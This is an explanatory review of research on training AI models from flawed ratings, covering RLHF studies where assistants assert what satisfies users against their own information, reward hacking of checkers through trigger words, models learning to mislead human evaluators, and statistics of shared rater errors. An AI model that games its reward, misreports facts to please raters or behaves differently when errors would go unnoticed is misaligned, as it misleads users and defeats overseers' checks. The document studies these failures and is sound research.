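In one of Wentworth's examples, waiting in line might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it, so a rating given afterwards mostly reflects the rides. In another, people misjudge how much a long commute will affect their happiness. It isn't clear that all of this is error. As Wentworth notes, measures of happiness before, during and after an activity don't agree well, and none of them is obviously the true label.

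Tyre then suggests that enough examples might determine the concept anyway. After a trillion examples of happy people, a system might still get some details wrong, but perhaps none that matter. Tyre wouldn't mind if the system counted digital copies of people as people, but would be horrified if it also counted beings that act happy but feel nothing.

Wentworth distinguishes two senses of "learning a concept", forming the concept and making plans that aim at it. A capable model will probably form a concept of happiness much like ours, even without labels, but its plans won't necessarily aim at that concept. After a lot of training on human ratings, Wentworth expects the plans to aim at the rating process itself. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky would be more pessimistic and expect the model not to form a humanlike concept at all.

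### Models that represent one answer and report another

Recent experiments bear on this distinction because they compare a model's statements with a separate measure of what it represents. One measure is the probability the model assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question. Another is a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to score how true the model represents a statement to be. Researchers who write about a model's "beliefs" mean measures like these.

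#### Training for satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied assistants in a simulated shop. A user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it lacks the feature, or no information either way. They compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, and used another language model to classify each assistant's claims. The results here are for Llama-3-8b, a small open model.

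| What the assistant's information shows | Claims the product has the feature, before RLHF | Claims it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last row is the clearest evidence, since the assistant had the correct information and usually contradicted it. In the middle row, the truth was unknown and the assistant gave good news anyway. Meanwhile, the share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose to over 80%.

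To test whether the model had lost track of the truth, Liang and colleagues measured how closely its claims followed its beliefs. Their index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement in a multiple-choice question and whether it claims the statement is true. The index is near 0 if claims depend closely on beliefs, even if the model always claims the opposite of what it believes, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They conclude that the model had mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it.

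The assistant had learned which claims get good ratings. It wasn't simulating a person's view of the facts, since users had no view about features they couldn't see. But the outcome matches the worry about the human simulator, in that the model received correct information that had little influence on its output.

#### Training on answers the model disbelieves

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested imitation of wrong answers more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model, on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They had a model write the wrong answers and then rewrite them three times to make them worse, and sorted the results into five levels of error, from small slips to nonsense.

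On new questions, the fine-tuned models wrote answers about as wrong as those they had trained on. But when a multiple-choice question included both the true answer and a wrong one, the same models still gave the true answer a higher probability, so the wrong labels had not erased their ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The more wrong the training answers were, the worse the probe became at telling answers of that kind from true ones. So the two measures of belief, the probe and the multiple-choice probabilities, disagreed after training, and it is unclear which better reflects what the model represents. Multiple-choice probabilities are a kind of output too, and fine-tuning on written answers may not have affected that format. A probe can fail if training changes how the model encodes truth.

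Training against the model's beliefs also made its answers to unrelated questions more misaligned. In mathematics, the share of these answers counted as misaligned rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong, while general ability hardly changed. In every subject, the models became more misaligned the less the original model had believed the training answers. Typical rater errors are probably at the mild end of this scale, since a mistake has to be plausible for many people to make it. The effect matters more for labels that a model confidently rejects, which may become more common as models surpass their raters.

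#### When the false answer replaces the true one

A model doesn't always retain the truth when it is trained on false answers. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time, using twelve recent events whose real outcome the model already favored. They generated one dataset by telling a model to state the false outcome and never admit that it was false. They generated the other by describing to a model a world where the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. The fine-tuned models saw only the resulting questions and answers, not those instructions.

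Both datasets trained the models to state the false outcome. But after training on the coherent story, most models' probes scored the false outcome as more true than the real one. These models were also less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the bare assertions, the further the probe still scored the real outcome above the false one, the more misaligned the model was. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

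This suggests that the pattern of wrong labels affects a model's beliefs as well as its answers. Scattered false labels may change only the answers, while a misconception shared by raters might also change the beliefs, because the resulting labels would fit together, more like the story. Nobody has tested this with real raters' mistakes. If it is true, the errors raters make most consistently would also be the hardest to correct by looking for true beliefs the model has kept.

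#### Errors that depend on the context

A model can also have two ways of answering and switch between them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe earlier work by Dubiński and colleagues, who trained models that were misaligned only when certain keywords or a certain context appeared. Diluting the bad data or later fine-tuning the models on harmless data made them appear aligned in general tests, but they were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training data.

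A human simulator would be hard to detect. It would answer correctly when people can check the answer, and wrongly only when people would be fooled. Tests that rely on human judgments can't distinguish it from a model that reports the truth, because people mislabel the cases where the two differ.

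## What happens when flawed ratings are used as rewards?

A model that learns from a fixed set of labels cannot affect which labels are wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the outputs that raters judge, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. If some wrong outputs get high ratings, the model can learn to write more of them, which raises the rater's error rate during training.

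In one common method, the model writes several answers to each question, and a checker gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to each answer it rejects. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. It therefore boosts a wrong answer that the checker accepts (a *false positive*) as much as an accepted right answer, and penalizes a right answer that the checker rejects (a *false negative*) as much as a rejected wrong one.

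A false positive is *exploitable* if the model can learn to produce whatever triggers it. Suppose a checker accepts every answer that contains a certain word. Perhaps only one answer in a hundred contains it at first, but all of those earn the reward, so the model learns to use the word more often. Most controlled experiments use programs as checkers, such as ones that compare an answer with an answer key, which lets researchers add errors on purpose and still know which answers are right.

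### How much random error training tolerates

Let FPR be the checker's false-positive rate and FNR its false-negative rate, and suppose that its errors are random. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − FNR and a wrong answer earns it with probability FPR. The right answer's average lead is therefore

J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

If a share c of the model's answers are right, the average reward is FPR + Jc. On average, a right answer scores J(1 − c) above this and a wrong answer scores Jc below it. With a perfect checker these gaps would be 1 − c and c, so random errors multiply the average adjustment by J. A checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones has J = 0.5, which halves the adjustment. The factor 1 − a − b has the same effect when labels are flipped at random. Some algorithms also divide by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the size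 of the factor but not its sign.

When J is positive, training should still move toward right answers, but more slowly. At J = 0 the rewards contain no information about which answers are right, and below zero they favor wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that code generation experiments by Rad and colleagues agree with this. However, false positives did somewhat more harm than false negatives at the same J. At J = 0.3, a model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives, 16.0 when most were false negatives, and 20.8 with correct rewards. A likely reason is that a model that is mostly wrong gives the checker many more chances to make false positives.

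Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In another study in the review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves J at 0.2. The language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. With half of the rewards flipped, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

But the formula doesn't always hold. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In other experiments, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers led to losses of 3.0 to 4.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips led to losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. They trained for a fixed time and penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. Random errors weaken the reward but not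 the penalty, so the two can balance at a lower accuracy, and further training may not close the gap. Part of the loss probably came from leaving out a standard limit on the size of each update, since restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

A rise in accuracy under noisy rewards also doesn't prove that the model learned from them. When one study rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B completely at random, the model's score on the same maths problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why Qwen's score rose. The training algorithm may have strengthened useful behaviours the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence that training can tolerate noisy rewards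 comes from a narrow range of models.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a checker that was always right and added one error pattern at a time. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, using four answers to each of 64 new questions per step, and then measured accuracy on 500 other questions.

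| Checker used in training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always right | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
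| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected right answers that contained the formula marker, the models first learned to stop using it and then learned arithmetic from the remaining rewards. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so its false-negative rate started near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both then improved at the task. A model can learn this way only if it can produce correct answers that the checker accepts, so it gets no signal in a subject where the checker rejects every answer.

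Systematic false positives were much more harmful. When the checker accepted answers that were nearly right, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. From then on, nearly all the answers in a group earned the reward, so none beat the average and training had nothing left to reinforce. Accuracy stopped rising, which Egashira and colleagues call a *plateau*.

The two trigger words led to different results because each came with a different way of answering. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start and then usually did the sum correctly. Models trained with "python" wrote code for the sum, followed by an "output" with an arbitrary number, because they could not run the code. The checker rewarded these answers every time, and the models lost their initial ability to do the sums.

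These patterns held across three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and in a model with 32 billion parameters. The task is simple, though, and the researchers chose the triggers by hand. Real checkers may make several kinds of error at once, and a model may never find some of them.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

The error rate at the start of training measures how often the checker is wrong about the answers the model gives at that point. It doesn't show which errors will become more common, or what the model will do less of as a result.

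Egashira and colleagues measured this second factor with what they call *conditional advantage*, which is how far answers containing a trigger are above or below their group's average when a perfect checker scores them. It is positive if those answers tend to be right and negative if they tend to be wrong. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

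| Phrase that earned a reward | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The first two phrases were about equally correlated with wrong answers. The more common one came to dominate the model's answers, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the problem, while the rarer one disappeared. An answer with the phrase always earned a reward of 1, while other answers earned 1 only if they were right, so the phrase gave less of an advantage as the model improved. If correct answers spread quickly enough, a rare phrase may never become common. The last two phrases were correlated with right answers, so they spread along with the correct method, and accuracy stopped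 rising once the phrase alone was enough to earn the reward.

In another test, lowering the checker's initial error rate made the result worse. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted nearly right answers and changed it to accept them only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but final accuracy fell, especially for OLMo. They suggest that errors on both sides of the right answer pull the model in opposite directions, while errors on one side push it steadily away from that answer.

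The effect also depends on how consistent the error is. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training was slow, but accuracy didn't stay near zero. At 50%, the model no longer exploited the word and learned almost normally. A wrong answer with the trigger earns an average reward of 0.8 or 0.5 in these cases, while an honest attempt earns an average reward equal to the model's accuracy. Qwen can reach about 86% accuracy on this task, so honest answers eventually earn more in both cases, though only slightly more at 80%. When the trigger works every time, its average reward is 1, which honest answers can't exceed at any level of accuracy.

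The same checker can also ruin one model and leave another unharmed. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in training, so the error didn't affect it. But checkers that accepted nearly right answers made that model worse, while the untuned models only levelled off with them.

When a perfect checker gave the rewards at one step in ten, the plateaus mostly turned into delays, but preventing the collapse took a perfect checker at every second step. The trigger usually stayed in the model's answers. Once every answer contained it, the flawed checker gave them all the same reward, so the model learned only from the perfect checker.

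### Leaky tests that did little damage

Not every systematic false positive is exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines errors already present in a popular set of programming tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these tasks for 400 steps. Half of the runs rewarded programs for passing the original tests, and the other half for passing a separate set of about a hundred tests per task.

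During training, the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger set. On new tasks, however, models trained with the original tests were only 0.20 points less accurate than those trained with the larger set, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the additional tests.

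Training does not seem to have taught the model to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set stayed about the same throughout training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. One reason may be that no trigger worked across tasks. "Certainly" works on every sum, but a wrong program that passes the tests for one task does not help with the next. Right and wrong programs that passed the tests also earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the wrong ones within a group.

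The main results also held in two other small models. But the experiment couldn't reliably detect a loss below about 1.5 points, and larger models or longer training might find exploits that these runs didn't. In the first model, the loss was slightly larger on tasks with leaky tests, at 1.6 points, but this exploratory result did not replicate clearly.

### When rejections teach a model not to answer

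False negatives can do lasting damage if the model has an easier way to avoid them than finding another right answer. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The checker was usually another language model that judged answers without an answer key.

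A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave in training about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. On new questions, the trained model refused to name 98% of such capitals that it had known before, although it still named those of present-day countries. It hadn't forgotten the answers, since it gave the right capital 94% of the time when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know".

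To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a different judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The model refused 31% of the questions about former capitals when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. The rewards can explain the jump at four rejections. The training set had 17 questions of this kind, and the model had got five wrong. If the checker also rejected those five, four more rejections left 8 of 17 answers accepted, which is just under half, so "I don't know" earned a higher average reward.

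Errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. Whether an error generalizes therefore depends on whether the model can recognize the kind of item the error applies to. Egashira and colleagues used sums with no option to abstain, so a model could avoid rejections only by changing how it gave the right answer.

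### From programs to people

The checkers in these experiments are programs or language models, not people. The formula for J applies to any rater whose errors are random, and a model can exploit a person's systematic error in the same way as a program's. Confident wording is an obvious candidate for a trigger, because it makes raters miss factual errors even before a model is trained on their ratings.

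But people differ from programs in ways that could make exploitation harder. A rater who saw made-up program output in answer after answer would probably notice, and the developer could change the instructions. People are also inconsistent, so a trick may fool only half of them. In the arithmetic experiment, the models didn't exploit a trigger that worked half of the time. On tasks where honest attempts mostly fail, though, such a trick would still earn more reward than honest attempts.

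Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training for approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the model improves. Suppose 20 of its 100 answers are wrong and reviewers catch 15 of them. If training removes those 15 mistakes and changes nothing else, only 5 answers are wrong, but reviewers miss all of them. The false-positive rate rises from 25% to 100%, and checking more answers in the same way won't reveal any mistakes.

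The theoretical paper *When Your AIs Deceive You* considers a rater who sees only part of what happened. A model trained on such ratings can learn to make its performance look better than it is, much as the tampering in the imaginary diamond vault left the video looking fine.

### Choosing by a noisy score

The rewards usually come from a reward model rather than directly from people. Fitting a reward model to ratings can turn random errors into systematic ones.

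Suppose 100 outputs are equally good, and each one's score is its true quality plus an independent random error drawn from a standard normal distribution. If we pick the output with the highest score, we pick the one with the largest error. On average, its score overstates its quality by about 2.5.

| Equally good outputs to choose from | Average overstatement of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
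| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

A reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so scoring the highest-rated output again doesn't reduce the error. If people had given the scores, many more ratings of that output would average out their random errors. The reward model's errors may have begun as raters' random mistakes, but they now depend on the content of the output, so a model in training can learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

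For example, suppose that in 20 of a dataset's comparisons, the two answers differ only in that one has a table, and that raters don't care about tables. The answer with a table might still win 13 of the 20 by chance. The Bradley–Terry model would then score answers with tables ln(13/7), or about 0.62 points, higher, and a model trained against this score would learn to add tables wherever it could. With 2,000 such comparisons, a gap of that size would be extremely unlikely. Collecting more ratings before fitting the reward model therefore reduces this error, but scoring an output again with the same reward model does not.

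Choosing by a noisy score can still be worthwhile. If the outputs' quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 outputs scores about 3.5 points above average. Half of that is real quality and half is error. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors with the same spread for every output. Rare but very large errors, as in the example of one overrated option in a million, are more dangerous.

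Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found this kind of inflation with language models as judges. Selecting the answers a judge preferred, with no further training, raised approval more than accuracy in both programming and competition maths.

### Models that became more convincing to people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model against a stand-in for human ratings makes it better at fooling people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs.

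For the reading task, they trained one version against a reward model fitted to human judgments of such arguments and another against a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the task. This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

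The researchers then asked 35 people with experience in reading tasks and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
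|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from training fixing easily spotted mistakes on other questions, as it did in the example with 100 answers. Raters also spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so the rise didn't come from them putting in less effort.

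The trained models' wrong answers had fewer visible flaws. Before training, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was relevant. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

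#### Criticism of the study

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the setup explain much of the result. In the reading task, neither reward model was given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. The model being trained was given only the first part of each passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, according to GPT-4o, that part lacked the information needed to answer the question. When a model can't find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on it, the model can increase its reward only by producing more plausible arguments.

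When Chandna and colleagues reran the training in their own copy of the original setup, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. They then repeated the version with the general reward model, but trained a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both models the full passages. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose.

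The rerun covers only one of the three cases and does not repeat the human study. The critique also reports that about a third of the programming tasks were cut short, but it does not test how much this mattered by retraining a model. An earlier posting of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original authors. They say that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text.

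The reply doesn't remove the main problem, since a developer who wanted correct answers wouldn't normally hide most of the text from the model. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human ratings makes models misleading, and it provides little information about the size of any such effect. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that training on a reward with almost no information about correctness can make wrong answers more convincing to people, even those who have the passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and note that the problem has already occurred in products trained on user feedback.

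#### Later evidence

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-32B to write abstracts for grant applications that resembled real ones. People who had a biomedical doctorate, or were studying for one, mistook its abstracts for real ones 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training. This shows that training can make outputs more convincing to experts, but the test didn't measure whether the science was right.

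Zhou's experiments measured correctness, but the raters were models. A small Qwen model judged its own answers to school maths problems without an answer key and trained on its verdicts. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, the gap between approval and accuracy did not widen, so the judge's verdicts had caused the widening, not the training method.

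Accuracy was so low because Zhou had kept the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time before this training, and afterwards approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 percentage points. Approval can't exceed 100%, so the gap can be large only on tasks where the model is often wrong.

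## Can systematic errors be found and corrected without the right answers?

Comparing raters with one another can reveal errors that only some of them make, but not an error they all make, because they would agree in the same way if they were all right. Correcting a shared error takes something more, such as a few trusted labels, a different kind of question, or an assumption about how people go wrong.

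### What agreement can reveal

Suppose three raters label the same items yes or no. Suppose also that half of the true labels are yes, that each rater is equally accurate whether the true label is yes or no, and that the raters' errors are independent given the true label. If a rater is right with probability p, let s = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a coin toss. For any two raters, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate equals the product of their values of s.

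Suppose raters A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's s, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So A's s is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which uses no true labels, gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

But 0.64 also has a negative square root. Raters who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree as often as raters who were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so we have to assume that the raters are more often right than wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that assuming this of one specified rater is enough.

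### The method of Dawid and Skene

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, extended this idea to any number of labels and to raters who err more in one direction than another. Their problem was compiling patient records when nobody knows the patient's true responses. The method works as follows:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
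2. Treat the guesses as correct. Estimate how common each true label is, and how often each rater records each label for items of each true class.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of every possible true label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

No round makes the recorded labels less probable under the model, and Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example of step 3 in which two raters record label 1 and a third records label 2.

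| | If the true label is 1 | If the true label is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How common the label is | 20% | 80% |
| First rater records 1 | 75% | 40% |
| Second rater records 1 | 65% | 30% |
| Third rater records 2 | 10% | 80% |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The second product is almost eight times the first, so label 2 has a probability of 89% even though the majority chose label 1. The method gives no weight to a rater whose answers are unrelated to the item, but a rater who is always wrong can be as informative as one who is always right.

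Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence. Most of the resulting labels had a high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much. However, that certainty is calculated on the assumption that the crowdworkers' errors were independent.

### When raters make the same errors

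Hard items break this assumption. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Suppose three raters are each right 90% of the time on four fifths of the items, with independent errors, but share a misconception that makes them all wrong on the other fifth. A second group of three raters performs the same on the first four fifths but finds the last fifth easy and gets it all right. If the last fifth has as many yes items as no items, both groups produce the same pattern of labels, so the method cannot distinguish them.

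| | All wrong on a fifth of items | All right on a fifth of items |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between any two raters | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy estimated from agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Actual accuracy of each rater | 72% | 92% |
| Actual accuracy of unanimous labels | 74% | 99.9% |

With three raters, the independent-error model fits these labels perfectly. With more raters, a statistician could notice that unanimous items are more common than independent errors would produce, but could not tell whether the unanimous labels are right or wrong.

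Kohli studied nine language models, and all nine were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items. On 22 of these they disagreed about which wrong label to give, which at least signals doubt. On the other 29 they were unanimous, so their votes looked just like those on the 290 items that all nine got right.

More elaborate models allow for some dependence:

- Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add the difficulty of each item to the method of Dawid and Skene, though they describe the result as a consensus category.
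- *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) lets raters share causes of error as long as the researcher has recorded those causes. The method fails if an unrecorded one remains.
- *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates which judges tend to vote together. In its three-judge example, a method that assumes independence picks the opposite label even when it is given each judge's correct error rates.

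Medical statisticians faced the same limits when they estimated the accuracy of diagnostic tests without knowing who was ill. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that ignoring dependence between tests can bias the estimates. But according to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, different models of that dependence give substantially different accuracies, and with ten or fewer tests the data are rarely enough to tell which model is right. The review proposes obtaining a definitive diagnosis for some of the patients instead.

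### Why a common error is invisible

Li and Cai give the general argument for numerical scores in one line of algebra. Each rater's score is the true score plus that rater's error. Adding any amount h to the true score and subtracting it from every rater's error leaves every recorded score unchanged.

The amount h can differ from item to item. For example, if all raters score confident answers one point too high, their scores are identical to those accurate raters would give if confident answers were one point better. Comparing raters shows only how far each one departs from the group's average, and adding more items, or more raters with the same error, doesn't change that.

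In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) studied what can be learned about the share of items whose true label is yes from the yes-or-no votes of a panel of language models. If the models' errors may depend on each other in any way, the votes are compatible with any share from 0% to 100%, because they might be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that true yes items get at least as many yes votes on average as true no items doesn't help, since unrelated votes satisfy that too. A 95% confidence interval that allows for every kind of dependence must therefore run from 0% to 100% at least nine times out of ten.

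Training a classifier together with a model of each rater doesn't by itself separate the raters' errors from the classifier's. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, show that infinitely many combinations of classifier and rater error rates fit the same labels. For example, the classifier might be right and the raters often wrong, or the raters might be perfect and the classifier might reproduce their labels. Tanno and colleagues choose the combination that attributes as much error as possible to the raters. They prove that this recovers the true error rates if, averaged over raters, the right label is more common than any particular wrong one, and if errors depend only on an image's true class. Because of the second condition, the proof doesn't cover misconceptions about particular kinds of image.

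#### Repeated checks

Shared errors also affect projects where reviewers check labels before accepting them. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right, and reviewers pass right labels 80% of the time. Half of the wrong labels have a feature that misleads reviewers, who pass these 80% of the time too. They pass the other half 30% of the time, so they pass 55% of wrong labels on average. A system that uses only this average and treats each check as independent will be far too confident that a label is right after several reviewers pass it.

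| Checks passed in a row | Chance the label is right, if checks were independent | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 5 | 87% | 67% |
| 10 | 98% | 67% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 67% |

After a few checks, nearly all the remaining wrong labels are misleading ones, which reviewers pass as often as right ones, so further checks can't separate the two. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that the usual method of updating can produce arbitrarily high confidence in a wrong label in this way. Their system keeps open both explanations for a label that passes, that it is right or that it is misleading, and evaluates other steps, such as asking someone for a fresh label instead of another check of the existing one. A fresh label helps only if the two explanations predict different answers. For example, if a long answer impresses the new rater as much as it impressed the reviewers,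 the new label adds no information.

In a test on FEVER, a set of factual claims, the system made no labelling errors and cost 2.67% less than a version that tracked the chance of error and the chance of bias separately. The system is optimal only when the developer already knows how common each bias is and how strongly it affects reviewers, which can't be estimated from reviewer agreement alone.

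### What trusted labels add, and what they cost

A *trusted label* comes from a source that doesn't share the raters' error, such as an expert with more time or a measurement of the real outcome. It fixes the true score for its item, so h can no longer vary for that item. Comparing raters' scores with experts' scores on a sample of items gives an estimate of the raters' shared error.

Suppose raters score answers half a point too high on average, and the difference between a rater's score and the expert's has a standard deviation of 2. With n trusted labels, the estimated average difference has a standard error of 2/√n. With 64 labels, the standard error is a quarter of a point, so the half-point bias equals two standard errors. Detecting a bias half as large at the same threshold takes four times as many labels.

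Even a rough measure of a panel's accuracy can greatly narrow the range of possible true rates. Suppose a panel flags 30% of comments as toxic, and a check against trusted labels shows that it catches at least 80% of toxic comments and clears at least 90% of harmless ones. By the formula of Chen and colleagues, the true share of toxic comments is between (0.3 + 0.9 − 1)/0.9 and 0.3/0.8, or 22% to 37.5%. This holds however strongly the panel members' errors depend on each other, provided the measured rates also apply to the new comments. In an application with three language models, using each model's tested accuracy made such a range about half as wide as using only the number of models that voted "toxic".

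Li and Cai worked out the cost for a developer who has several flawed supervisors and must decide how much weight to give each one's labels when training a student. Trusted labels are needed only to learn about the truth along the directions in which the candidate students differ. With m supervisors there are at most m − 1 such directions, however complex the student is. For n trusted labels, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most

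v²(m − 1)/n,

where v² limits the average squared size of the trusted labels. With labels of +1 and −1, v² is 1, so five supervisors and 400 trusted labels give an expected loss of at most 0.01 in squared error. Li and Cai also proved that in the worst case no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

A related decision is whether to train a student on a supervisor's labels or use those labels directly. In simulations, Li and Cai counted the trusted labels needed to decide correctly for every supervisor in a set, with a 10% chance of any mistake. As the set grew from 2 to 256 supervisors, the count stayed between 100 and 110 when the supervisors were copies of each other, and rose from 175 to 749 when they were unrelated. These counts are modest, but they come from the same simplified, synthetic setting as Li and Cai's other results.

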